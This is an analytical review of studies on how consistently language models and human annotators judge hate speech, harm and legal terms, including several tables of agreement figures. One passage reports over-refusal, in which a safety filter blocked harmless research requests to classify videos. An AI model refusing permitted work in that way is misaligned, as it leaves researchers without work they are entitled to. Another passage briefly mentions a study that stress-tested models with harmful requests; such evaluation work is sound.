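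American judges have begun to put such questions to chatbots. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one judge who asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means, and another who asked whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for more than an hour when it is 37 °C (98 °F) outside. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's reading of a disputed term depends on how someone asks. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance, including one in which a driver's policy covers car "accessories" and a minor accident damages his car's navigation system. They asked whether the insurance covers the loss, and worded the question in nine ways, including "yes or no", "no or yes", a choice between A and B, the same choice in reverse order, and "do you disagree that he is not covered?"

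Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same verdict in all nine forms of the question. This low figure partly reflects weak models and confusing wording. Many of the models were small or had no training in following instructions, and three gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked "yes or no". A model that always says "yes" contradicts itself when the question is negated, and people also find "do you disagree that he is not covered?" confusing. Without the four most troublesome forms, 33 percent of combinations were fully consistent. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios.

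Even so, the form of the question alone can determine the verdict. When Purushothama and colleagues replaced "do you agree that he is covered?" with "do you agree that he is not covered?", the share of "covered" verdicts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model shifted by 46 percentage points. They warn that a lawyer could try different wordings until the model gives the answer the client wants.

### Adding a definition

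Telling a model what a disputed word means might make its verdicts more consistent. Santos (2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The model classified 3,728 short texts from HateCheck, a public test of hate speech detection, under three conditions: with no definition, with two articles of Bulgarian law, and with Reddit's rule against hate.

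Santos computed the model's probabilities once for each text and then drew 50 random verdicts from them. Without a definition, two verdicts on the same text matched 95.8 percent of the time. The rate fell to 95.2 percent with Reddit's rule and 93.4 percent with Bulgarian law. These drops are statistically significant but small, and they come from one small model and two definitions. The model's probabilities also moved further from HateCheck's labels. This is weaker evidence that the definitions made its judgments worse, because a model that correctly applies a narrow legal definition should sometimes disagree with labels based on a broader one.

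Santos suggests that the definitions conflict with the notion of hate speech that the model learned in training. Any long addition to the prompt may also have had the same effect, and a control text of similar length could test this. At a temperature of zero, these differences would be almost impossible to see, because the software would return the more probable label nearly every time. Even at that setting, repeated runs matched on only 98.2 percent of texts when the model processed them one at a time. Processing them in groups of 32 gave more usable probabilities, although each text was still a separate prompt. Whether fuller definitions help larger models depends on what the definition says about the borderline cases.

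### Where the changes cluster

Changes in verdicts would be easier to accept if they occurred only on cases that divide people. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva find that instability is concentrated in ambiguous dilemmas, but they infer ambiguity from the models' answers, not from how people voted. When a model's verdicts on a post varied more across repeated runs, they also changed more often when the post was altered. The strength of this relationship is unclear because the correlations are 0.37 to 0.71 in the paper's abstract but 0.23 to 0.49 in its results section.

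Verdicts that blamed no one changed most often, though the paper gives two different rates for them, 54.0 and 30.2 percent. Verdicts that blamed only the other person changed least, at 8.9 percent. Results from the reasoning models provide some evidence that the dilemmas themselves cause the difficulty. When one of these models rechecked its conclusion about a dilemma, the others did so on the same dilemma 85.2 percent of the time. Agreement between models was also lower on the dilemmas with the most rechecking (24.6 percent) than on those with the least (81.7 percent).

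The appeals cases test the connection with human opinion more directly, because human judges had disagreed about every one of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave the same answer all 20 times on almost nine tenths of the cases. The three models were also unstable on largely different cases, with only 24 of the 500 unstable for all three, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if their instability had been unrelated. A split among judges therefore doesn't mean that a given model will answer inconsistently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme included no unanimous decisions for comparison, so their results don't measure how much a split raises the chance of inconsistent answers.

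A platform that looks for borderline cases by running one model several times will therefore miss many of them. Running several different models would catch more, but it would also flag cases where one model has a quirk that no person shares.

### The cases seen just before

Earlier cases can affect a human rater's verdict on later ones. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) found that people widen a concept as its instances become rarer. Participants asked to pick out blue dots began to call some purple dots blue when blue ones became scarce. Participants also judged more neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became scarce, and rejected more innocuous research proposals when unethical ones did. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

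After a platform removes most of its vicious posts, a moderator may start to flag posts she would once have allowed. She may believe she is applying the same standard, and her verdicts on clear cases would not reveal the change.

No published study seems to have tested this effect on language models. It can't occur if each message is judged in a fresh prompt, since the model has no record of earlier messages. It could occur if a platform puts fifty messages in one prompt or keeps a long conversation going. To test for it, researchers could place the same borderline messages among many clearly harmful ones in some prompts and few in others, and see whether the borderline verdicts change. They would need to shuffle the messages so that their order didn't cause the difference.

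### Different models on the same post

Before researchers studied language models in this way, they had noticed that equally accurate classifiers can contradict each other. Training usually begins from random numbers, so the same developers can train many different classifiers on the same labelled posts. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) studies this in toxic speech detection. It considers the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that perform about as well as a reference model and is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The paper defines the arbitrariness of a collection of posts as the share on which at least two models in the set disagree.

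Equally accurate models can still disagree often. Two classifiers that each judge 90 percent of posts correctly can disagree on up to 20 percent if they make their mistakes on different posts. The share of posts with conflicting verdicts also grows with the number of models compared. If each of ten models is the lone dissenter on a different 2 percent of posts, any two of them disagree on only 4 percent, but 20 percent of posts get conflicting verdicts from some pair. Whether the people who wrote those posts are silenced may depend on which of the ten equally good models the platform installed.

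Systems from different companies also differ in their training data and their makers' policies. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: two dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Google's Perspective, a specialised content moderation tool. According to TUN's *Divergence in AI Models’ Hate Speech Detection Revealed in New Study*, the test's 1.3 million artificial sentences used both neutral words and slurs for 125 groups, defined by religion, disability, age and other characteristics.

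Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the systems differ systematically in where they draw the boundary of harmful content. The clearest example is their handling of sentences that combine a slur with praise, such as "All [slur] are great people". The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful regardless of the praise, whereas other systems seemed to give priority to the overall sentiment. Using artificial sentences lets the researchers change one word at a time and isolate its effect. But the results can't show how often the systems would disagree about a platform's real posts, few of which both praise and insult a group.

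On the Reddit dilemmas, which used real text, pairs of models agreed on 63.4 to 77.3 percent of verdicts, averaging 70.8 percent. Random variation within each model explains little of the disagreement. If three runs of a model fail to agree on 8.3 percent of posts, any two of those runs conflict on about 5.5 percent, while two different models conflict on about 29 percent. So at least four fifths of the disagreement between models comes from stable differences between them, which asking each model several times would not remove.

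On the appeals cases, the models agreed with one another 70 to 79 percent of the time, but with the court's decision only 46 to 54 percent of the time. Similar training may explain this difference. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest another explanation, which is that the short case summaries favoured one side, whereas the judges had read the full record.

Models may also agree where people don't. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules prescribed what to do, all 29 raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models followed or came close to the majority. Only one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came near the minority reading.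 A panel of the 26 models would make the question look almost settled, although the human majority was two people. Choosing the model that agrees best with the examiners would not solve this, because that method favours the majority reading.

### A different threshold or a different ordering?

Two models that disagree about harmful messages may rank them in the same order and stop at different points, or they may rank them differently. Suppose that three models score four messages, and each flags any message that scores at least 0.5:

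| Message | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic remark about a report | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Insult copied to the whole team | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Friendly remark containing a slur | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Threat of violence | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Model A flags the slur and the threat, while B flags only the threat. Lowering B's cutoff to 0.3 makes its verdicts identical to A's, because both rank the messages in the same order. C flags the insult and the threat, and no cutoff can make it match A, because any cutoff low enough to catch the slur also catches the insult. The systems that disagree about praise containing a slur probably rank messages in different orders, as A and C do. A system that reacts mainly to slurs will rank such praise above a hostile sentence without a slur, and one that reacts mainly to sentiment will do the opposite.

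Yes-or-no verdicts alone are enough for a rough test of whether changing one model's cutoff could settle its disagreements with another. The test uses two counts, the messages that only the first model flags and the messages that only the second flags. Lowering the second model's cutoff can only add flags, so the messages it alone flags stay in dispute, and raising the cutoff likewise leaves the messages that only the first model flags in dispute. Whatever the new cutoff, the number of remaining disagreements is at least the smaller of the two counts. If one count is zero, a different cutoff might settle every disagreement.

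In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), GPT-4o sometimes judged the same answer differently after it was translated. The researchers tested whether ten models would help with harmful requests in seven languages after reading a web page. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. To check these labels, the researchers had GPT-4o rate English translations of samples of the answers. The label stayed the same for 72.4 percent of one set of answers in Igbo, 83.1 percent in Swahili, 82.7 percent in Lao and 94.7 percent in Haitian Creole.

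After the 163 answers in the Igbo set were translated into English, GPT-4o changed 31 labels from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. It was therefore stricter on the English versions overall, and a higher cutoff for calling them harmful might remove much of the difference, but at least 14 disagreements would remain. In a Swahili set, 8 labels changed one way and 9 the other, so the overall rate of harm stayed almost the same even though one label in ten had changed.

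Most of the changes in the first Igbo set were near the cutoff. When only ratings of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, agreement was about 90 percent or higher in all the Igbo and Swahili sets. So the typical disputed answer got a 3 in one language and a lower rating in the other. In the rubric, a 2 means the model held back without endorsing the request, and a 3 means it engaged with the request without taking precautions. Translation errors also contributed. Microsoft's translator and a second system each produced an English version of a smaller Igbo sample, and GPT-4o's labels on the two versions matched only 72.6 percent of the time.

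Two judges can differ mostly in how readily they call an answer harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated answers in the same four languages and agreed with GPT-4o on 72.7 to 86.4 percent of them. It called fewer answers harmful in every language, and in most disagreements GPT-4o called the answer harmful and Gemini called it safe. Nawal and colleagues conclude that the absolute rate of harm depends on the judge. Judges can still agree on which of two conditions has more harm, even when their rates differ. The harm rate measured by GPT-4o rose from 50.3 to 57.4 percent when four of the models had to answer in the language of the web page instead of English. The rate measured by a third judge, GPT-5.5, was lower for the same answers but also rose, from 48.7 to 54.1 percent.

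With a better cutoff, GPT-4 matched the majority on 83 percent of the insurance scenarios, compared with 61 percent for a rule that always says "covered". About 30 people had judged each scenario. Purushothama and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each model's probabilities to the share of people who answered "covered", and set the cutoff where the line predicted an even split. At that point GPT-4 still leaned towards "not covered", so it was more reluctant than people to say that the insurance applied. The researchers set and tested the cutoff on the same human answers, so GPT-4 would probably do slightly worse on new scenarios.

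Another cutoff might match a few more, but some of the remaining disagreement comes from how GPT-4 ranks the claims. In one scenario, an artist fills her bath with paint to dip her sculptures in, the bath cracks, and the paint damages the walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 percent of people agreed. A cutoff high enough to reject her claim would probably also reject many claims that most people accept.

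## Where models and people disagree

When a language model's judgment of a message differs from the human label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the message may be a borderline case with no right answer. We can't tell which from the number of disagreements alone. We also need to know how often people disagree with one another about the same material, and what the disputed cases have in common.

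### How much people agree with one another

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, all posted within one day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using definitions that followed Twitter's policy at the time. A tweet was hateful if it attacked a protected group, such as a religion or a nationality, or incited violence against it, and offensive if it was abusive but didn't target such a group. The researchers hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if the annotator missed any. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50.

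Kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The difference may reflect the annotators rather than the languages, because only three people labelled all 45,000 tweets in each language, and another three might have agreed more or less. Only about 0.3 percent of tweets were hateful, so the overall kappa depends almost entirely on how consistently people separated offensive tweets from neutral ones. The first author then reviewed every tweet that anyone had called hateful and corrected some labels. A model that disagrees with one of these labels may therefore be disagreeing with one researcher's reading of the policy.

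Models also look worse at recognising hate because it is rare. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. If a classifier caught 90 percent of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged only 2 percent of the rest, the hateful tweets it flagged would make up 0.26 percent of all tweets and the non-hateful ones 1.99 percent. About 88 percent of the tweets it flagged would therefore not be hateful. A high share of wrongly flagged tweets is thus weak evidence that a model draws the line differently from people.

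Of the tweets that the best specialised classifiers scored in the top 0.5 percent for hate, 38 percent were offensive but attacked no protected group. Classifying these as hateful is a mistake under Twitter's definition, although someone with a broader idea of hate might disagree. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it, which is a mistake under almost any definition.

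### Agreement as a share of the human figure

A kappa of 0.42 between a model and people may be respectable if two people reach only 0.50, so some researchers divide the first figure by the second. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) asked two native speakers in each of three countries to label 100 TikTok videos as harmful or not harmful. Each pair then discussed their disagreements and agreed on joint labels. The researchers compared these with labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received eight still frames from each video, its caption and a transcript.

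| Cohen's kappa | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two people, before discussion | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Between Gemini and the joint labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Second figure as a share of the first | 69% | 71% | 74% |

Gemini appears to do much worse in France than in Italy, but relative to the human figure, it does about equally well in all three countries. Saffari and Pierri conclude that the French result mainly reflects weak reference labels. If two people often disagree about which videos are harmful, even a very good model will often contradict the label they end up with.

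The evidence for equal shares is thin, however. With fewer than 100 videos per country, the 95 percent confidence interval for Gemini's kappa in France runs from 0.03 to 0.52. That is 7 to 124 percent of the human figure, even if we treat the human figure as exact. The French sample also had about four harmless videos for every harmful one, which tends to lower kappa for both people and models.

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although Saffari and Pierri call the human figure a ceiling. Suppose half the videos are harmful, every video has a right answer, and two people are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. Both are right on 81 percent of videos and both are wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent, for a kappa of 0.64. A model that is always right agrees with each of them on 90 percent, for a kappa of 0.80.

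In this example, the highest kappa a model can reach with one person is the square root of the kappa between two people. That maximum is 0.65 in France, 0.81 in Italy and 0.69 in Sweden, and Gemini reaches 45, 57 and 51 percent of it, respectively. Joint labels should contain fewer mistakes than one person's, so the maximum for them would be higher still. These percentages are lower and less similar than the earlier ones, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference between countries to the labels.

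This calculation treats every human disagreement as somebody's mistake. If a video is truly borderline and the public is evenly divided, any verdict will contradict half the public. A low human kappa can therefore mean that people are careless or that many cases are borderline, and dividing by it doesn't distinguish between the two.

Some of the disagreement comes from missing information. When Gemini received only the caption and transcript, its kappa over all three countries fell from 0.42 to 0.17. Its verdicts also depend on how it receives a video. Saffari and Pierri later ran Gemini twice on 5,108 videos, once with the frames and text and once with the full clip but no caption, and the two sets of verdicts had a kappa of only 0.61.

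Compared with the joint labels, Gemini was lenient. It missed 48 videos that people had called harmful and flagged 24 that they had called harmless. Gemini and the people both labelled another 52 videos harmful, but they chose the same main category of harm for only 15. They often chose neighbouring categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive content, so the mismatch may matter little to a platform that removes both. It matters more if the platform penalises them differently.

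### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the group it targets have begun to use among themselves, often to express solidarity. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three of them, the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. For each slur, six to nine members of the targeted group (Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women) judged 100 posts. They said whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first supposing that its author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author did not.

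The researchers compared the share of annotators who answered "yes" with the score that Google's Perspective gave the post. For the n-word, the average gap was 42 percentage points when annotators assumed the author was Black and 14 points when they assumed the author was not. Perspective never scored a post with this word below 0.40. The gaps were almost equal for the f-word, at 31 and 30 points, and were 18 and 22 points for the b-word.

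Perspective receives only the text, so a post gets the same score whoever wrote it. The two gaps for the n-word differ by 28 points, so the annotators' answers must have shifted by at least that much on average when the supposed author changed, and no single score could match both sets of answers. Perspective's scores fit the word better when an outsider uses it, and are too high when Black users write it to one another.

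Other gaps were plain errors by the classifier on posts whose wording the annotators had understood. One post said that smoking twenty cigarettes at once was insane, using a British slang word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur. Perspective's score was 70 points higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post. Another post paraphrased a song lyric.

Community members disagreed among themselves, so there was no single community verdict to replace Perspective's. Even when the question specified the author's group, agreement on whether to report a post was low (Krippendorff's alpha between −0.06 and 0.25). This was partly because annotators read posts differently. One post said that women, for whom it used the b-word, "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé and another found it nonsensical, so they described its context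 in opposite ways. In interviews, annotators also traced their different views to their upbringing and their own history with the word.

Developers sometimes propose letting members of the targeted group decide what counts as hate speech against it. These results suggest that such a panel would still disagree, and that a majority label would hide the disagreement. The alphas may be lower than a platform would see, because the annotators received no training and applied their own ideas of hate speech. The annotators also came from professional networks in AI, so they don't represent their communities. Still, disagreement within such a small and similar group is evidence against treating a community's opinion as uniform.

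### Old words and harmless requests

Words in historical texts raise a similar problem. *LLMs as Annotators*, by Zhao, Siro and Hollink, used 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers printed between 1890 and 1941. Each contained one of 88 words that museums and archives might now want to flag. Human annotators, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B judged whether the word was contentious in that context. *Inheems* ("indigenous"), for example, can be derogatory when used for a person but is neutral when used for a plant.

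The models did very well on the clearest cases. GPT-4o matched the experts' verdict 99 percent of the time when all annotators agreed. When crowdworkers' verdicts are included with the experts', it matched the shared verdict on 92 percent of the 1,254 unanimous excerpts. It matched the majority on 84 percent of all excerpts, which implies that it did so on about 72 percent of the excerpts that divided people.

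GPT-4o's answer differed from the label on roughly 100 excerpts where annotators were unanimous and on a larger number where they were divided. The unanimous cases are better evidence of error, because in the divided cases some annotators had given the same answer as the model. But even unanimous labels can be mistaken when a word has changed its meaning.

Models and people disagreed in opposite directions on two of the Dutch words. *Koppensneller* means "headhunter", but in one excerpt it named a kind of knife, and the models tended to flag such uses anyway. *Marron* can refer to a person who escaped slavery or to the colour brown, and people flagged it more often than the models did when it meant "brown". Zhao and colleagues suggest that annotators may not have known the older sense, or may have reacted to the word's history. If they didn't know that sense, their labels are wrong where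 they differ from the models' answers.

GPT-4o flagged a larger share of excerpts than people did for 44 of the 88 words and a smaller share for 11. Whether a model over-flags depends on the prompt, however. Llama was much stricter than people when given the full annotation instructions, wrongly flagging between 17 and 34 percent of all excerpts and missing very few contentious ones. It was more lenient than people when the prompt only asked whether the word was potentially offensive, derogatory or hurtful, wrongly flagging 5 to 7 percent and missing between a third and a half of the contentious ones.

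A chatbot makes a related mistake when it refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, because the request resembles a harmful one. AI developers call this over-refusal. Saffari and Pierri encountered a version of it during their TikTok audit. Google's safety filter blocked 64 of about 5,300 requests to classify a video from its frames, even though the prompt explained that the goal was to keep minors from seeing harmful content. The filter blocked about 4.8 percent of the videos found by searching for nudity.

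Whether those blocks were mistakes depends on whether the filter should judge the user's purpose or the videos themselves. The researchers' request was harmless, but some of the videos may not have been, and a company may have reasons to refuse certain images whatever the user's purpose. The blocks also removed some of the most explicit videos from the count of harmful ones. Results can therefore be biased even when the overall refusal rate is low, if the refusals fall mainly on one kind of material.

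### Moral demands that a text only implies

Models can also miss a moral judgment because the text doesn't state it. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer et al., 2025) collects German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to newspapers. It defines a moralization as a passage that appeals to a moral value to support a demand. Sometimes the demand is explicit, as in "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." The complaint that women still earn less than men, although the constitution guarantees equality, only implies a demand for equal pay.

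Five language models judged 150 of these passages with seven different prompts each. They disagreed with people most often by labelling passages as moralizations when people did not. The models applied the label to 59 percent of passages, compared with an average of 38 percent for three experts and 23 to 24 percent for two student assistants. Many of these false alarms came from words like "duty" or "right" in neutral descriptions and quotations. When the models missed a moralization, it was mainly because they did not recognize the demand, especially if it was implied.

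Whether the models flagged too many passages depends on which human judgments they are compared with. The corpus's labels, which had gone through several rounds of review, classed 73 of the 150 passages (49 percent) as moralizations. The models' figure was 10 percentage points higher, and the experts' was 11 points lower. The experts, who included the project's leader, had the same detailed instructions as the models. The researchers defined "moralization" themselves as a technical term, so their definition should settle more cases than ordinary usage does for "harm". Even so, when the experts judged the passages again, they identified considerably fewer moralizations than the corpus's labels did.

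Becker and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface cues, while people pick up subtler cases. As evidence, they report that 90 percent of the passages that people and models both clearly called moralizations were dense with moral words, compared with 25 percent of those both clearly called neutral. But since people and models agreed on all these passages, people could have relied on the same cues. The models' false alarms over neutral uses of moral words are better evidence.

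Models and people clearly disagreed in only 12 of the 150 cases, where at least 80 percent of the model outputs gave one verdict and at least four of the five people gave the other. These 12 cases are the most useful to examine for a real difference in how models and people understand the concept. In the other cases, a single yes-or-no comparison may show only which side of a divided group the researcher happened to sample.

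### Contested taboos in South-East Asia

People within one country can disagree about what is harmful there. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models could recognise harmful requests about local customs and taboos in seven South-East Asian countries. Native speakers wrote one set of prompts, intending each to be either safe or unsafe. The researchers based another set on lists of things people should not do in each country, building requests for content that encouraged them. Four annotators judged whether each request in this second set was safe, because some of the acts might be legal or widely accepted.

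The study scores each model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if the model ranks every harmful prompt above every safe one. On the first set, GPT-4o scored 98.9 in English and 98.1 in the local languages. On the second, it scored 65.2 and 59.7. The prompts had the same content in every language, so translation lowered GPT-4o's score by at most about six points. Its scores differed much more between the two sets of prompts.

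Some of that difference comes from the score itself. A model that ranks prompts at random gets a score roughly equal to the percentage of prompts that are harmful. The first set had roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, so random ranking would score about 50. The second set contained many disputed prompts that the researchers counted as safe, so a smaller share of its prompts were harmful and random ranking would score lower.

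The disputed prompts were labelled "sensitive" because the annotators reached no clear majority. Criticism of the Thai royal family is one example. Tasawong and colleagues explain that insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand, whereas criticising it is legal but strikes some people as inappropriate. Annotators who know Thai law and customs still disagree about whether such criticism is harmful, so more knowledge of either would not settle the question.

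The models could answer only "safe" or "harmful", so the researchers had to give each sensitive case one of those labels. They labelled sensitive requests safe, because a model can still answer them carefully, and sensitive answers harmful, because a risky answer might reach the user. This is a reasonable policy for a cautious developer. A model that ranks every sensitive text between the safe and harmful ones loses no points on either requests or answers. But if it must use one fixed cutoff, it will give sensitive requests and sensitive answers the same verdict, and so contradict the researchers' labels on one of the two. Those contradictions result from the labelling policy, not from a misunderstanding of the culture.

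The "sensitive" label also misses some disputed cases. When the public is evenly divided on a prompt, four annotators will split two against two only 37.5 percent of the time, so the "safe" and "harmful" groups probably contain some prompts that are as contested as the sensitive ones.

### Does confidence fall where people disagree?

A model that recognised borderline cases would be less confident about them. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 10,753 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not by five trained annotators. The researchers grouped the tweets by whether the vote was 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. They ran each model at five temperatures from 0 to 1 and used the share of "offensive" answers as its confidence. They then averaged the squared difference between this share and the share of annotators who had answered "offensive".

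| Annotators' vote | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o matches the majority | 94% | 81% | 60% |
| One of the five annotators, picked at random, matches it | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o's average squared error | 0.051 | 0.127 | 0.193 |
| Squared error of an always certain model with the same accuracy | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.240 |

As with *HateXplain*, the annotators' agreement with the majority falls at least as much in ambiguous cases as the models' accuracy does. Lu and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as a sign that models struggle with these cases, but the unanimous tweets are better evidence that GPT-4o made mistakes, because it contradicted all five annotators on 6 percent of them.

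GPT-4o was overconfident on tweets that split annotators 3–2. Its squared error was 0.193, much closer to the 0.240 of a model that is always certain than to the error of a model that gives every such tweet a confidence of 0.5. That model's error would be only 0.01, because the annotators' share is either 0.4 or 0.6. On these tweets, each model's agreement with itself across runs stayed above a kappa of 0.75, but the models agreed much less with one another.

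The method exaggerates the models' confidence somewhat, because low temperatures suppress random variation. A model that answers "offensive" 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so about 75 percent of the time on average over the five settings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated their test on the Dutch newspapers using only a temperature of 1. Both models flagged most excerpts either on every run or on none, while the share of people who flagged an excerpt often fell between those extremes. Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so their figures may not hold for current ones.

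Models also leaned slightly towards calling disputed tweets offensive. When three annotators had called a tweet inoffensive and two had called it offensive, the models agreed with the majority only 46 percent of the time on average. The models' threshold for offence is stricter than the majority's, but a sizeable minority shares it, so whether it is a fault depends on whom the platform wants to protect and how much legitimate speech it is willing to lose.

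Adding labelled examples to the prompt made GPT-4o more accurate, but it remained as certain as before and its confidence became no more realistic. With examples from the 5–0 and 4–1 groups, it agreed with the majority on 63.9 percent of the 3–2 tweets in the test set, up from 60.9 percent, but its squared error also rose, from 0.192 to 0.203.

### Sorting clear cases and grading borderline ones

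A model can be very good at telling harmful messages from harmless ones but poor at judging how borderline a message is. Suppose everyone calls a death threat harmful, half of people call the manager's message to his junior colleague harmful, and nobody objects to a note of thanks. One model gives the three messages probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. Both models classify the threat and the note correctly and rank all three messages in the right order. But the first model scores the manager's message almost as high as the death threat, while the second gives it a probability equal to the share of people who call it harmful.

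A test with only clear cases, such as threats and thank-you notes, could not distinguish these models. GPT-4o was almost perfect at ranking prompts that native speakers wrote as safe or unsafe, but did poorly on contested taboos. These results are compatible because the first shows only that GPT-4o can recognise typical examples of local harms, not whether its scores rise gradually as more people object or jump from one extreme to the other.

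Testing how well a model predicts people's verdicts on borderline cases takes many more human verdicts per case than testing it on clear ones. Lu and colleagues report that the correlation between GPT-4o's confidence and the annotators' votes was 0.81 on unanimous tweets but only 0.23 on tweets that split the annotators 3–2. Some of that drop was inevitable, because it is easier to separate tweets that all five annotators found offensive from tweets that none did than to predict whether three objected or two. That one-vote difference might have gone the other way with another panel.

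## Whether fuller written rules make verdicts consistent

Detailed guidelines can make people much more consistent, as Röttger and colleagues found with hate speech. They might also help language models, which can process a long document afresh for every message. But Santos found that adding a definition made a small model's verdicts slightly less repeatable, so a longer prompt is not enough unless it settles borderline cases and the model applies it.

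### From a paragraph to a rulebook

Short definitions often leave borderline cases open because they repeat the concept being defined. For example, OpenAI describes harassment in its moderation service as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". This doesn't help a moderator decide whether the manager's message is harassment.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced such definitions with a rulebook, or "constitution", for each category of harm. Their harassment rulebook has over 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent (which excludes mere criticism) and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The model follows a flowchart to check these elements in order, and should not flag a conversation that lacks even one.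 In doubtful cases, it should flag the conversation only if every element is unambiguously present. The rulebook also contains worked examples, rulings on neighbouring categories and decisions on past disputes.

The manager's message to his junior colleague has a real target, but it is partly criticism, and one message is not sustained. "Find other work" might be a threat. The list of elements does not settle the case, but the rulebook also has an instruction about doubtful cases. Since the elements are not all unambiguously present, a model that follows that instruction should probably leave the message alone.

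Each rulebook requires two verdicts, one on whether somebody tried to cause harm and one on whether harmful material appeared. If a user asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the intent is harmful but the content is not. With a single label, one rater might judge the request and another the reply. Separating the verdicts removes this ambiguity, although each verdict can still be borderline.

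Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, improve the rulebooks in a loop:

1. Models from different companies label the same 200 to 300 conversations.
2. Where they disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a section of the rulebook and drafts a ruling.
3. A person accepts, changes or rejects the draft.
4. The models label the conversations again, to check that the ruling settles the dispute without causing new ones.

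Under one such ruling for harassment, a threat quoted in a report of abuse does not count as harmful content. Under another, a user who asks the model to polish a threatening text has harmful intent. The loop needs models from different companies, since models from the same family may agree because of a shared bias rather than a clear rule.

### How much disagreement the rulebooks removed

Berlin and Swanda tested the rulebooks on WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category, they sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's existing system had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. Six models labelled every conversation once with a paragraph definition and once with the rulebook. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations five of them disagreed with the sixth, Claude Opus 4.6.

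| Model compared with Opus 4.6 | Harassing intent, paragraph | Harassing intent, rulebook | Hateful content, paragraph | Hateful content, rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The largest reduction was 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassing intent. There was less room for improvement on hate speech, and Gemini's fall from 2.5 to 1.7 is well within the margin of error. The harassment rulebook helped GPT-5.4 Nano less, in relative terms, than any model except the gpt-oss model, and Nano still disagreed with Opus far more often than the larger models did. In 93 percent of these disagreements, Nano had flagged a conversation that Opus had not, often because it reacted to harmful keywords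 and ignored exclusions, such as by treating fictional characters as real targets. A long rulebook therefore helps most when the model is capable enough to follow it.

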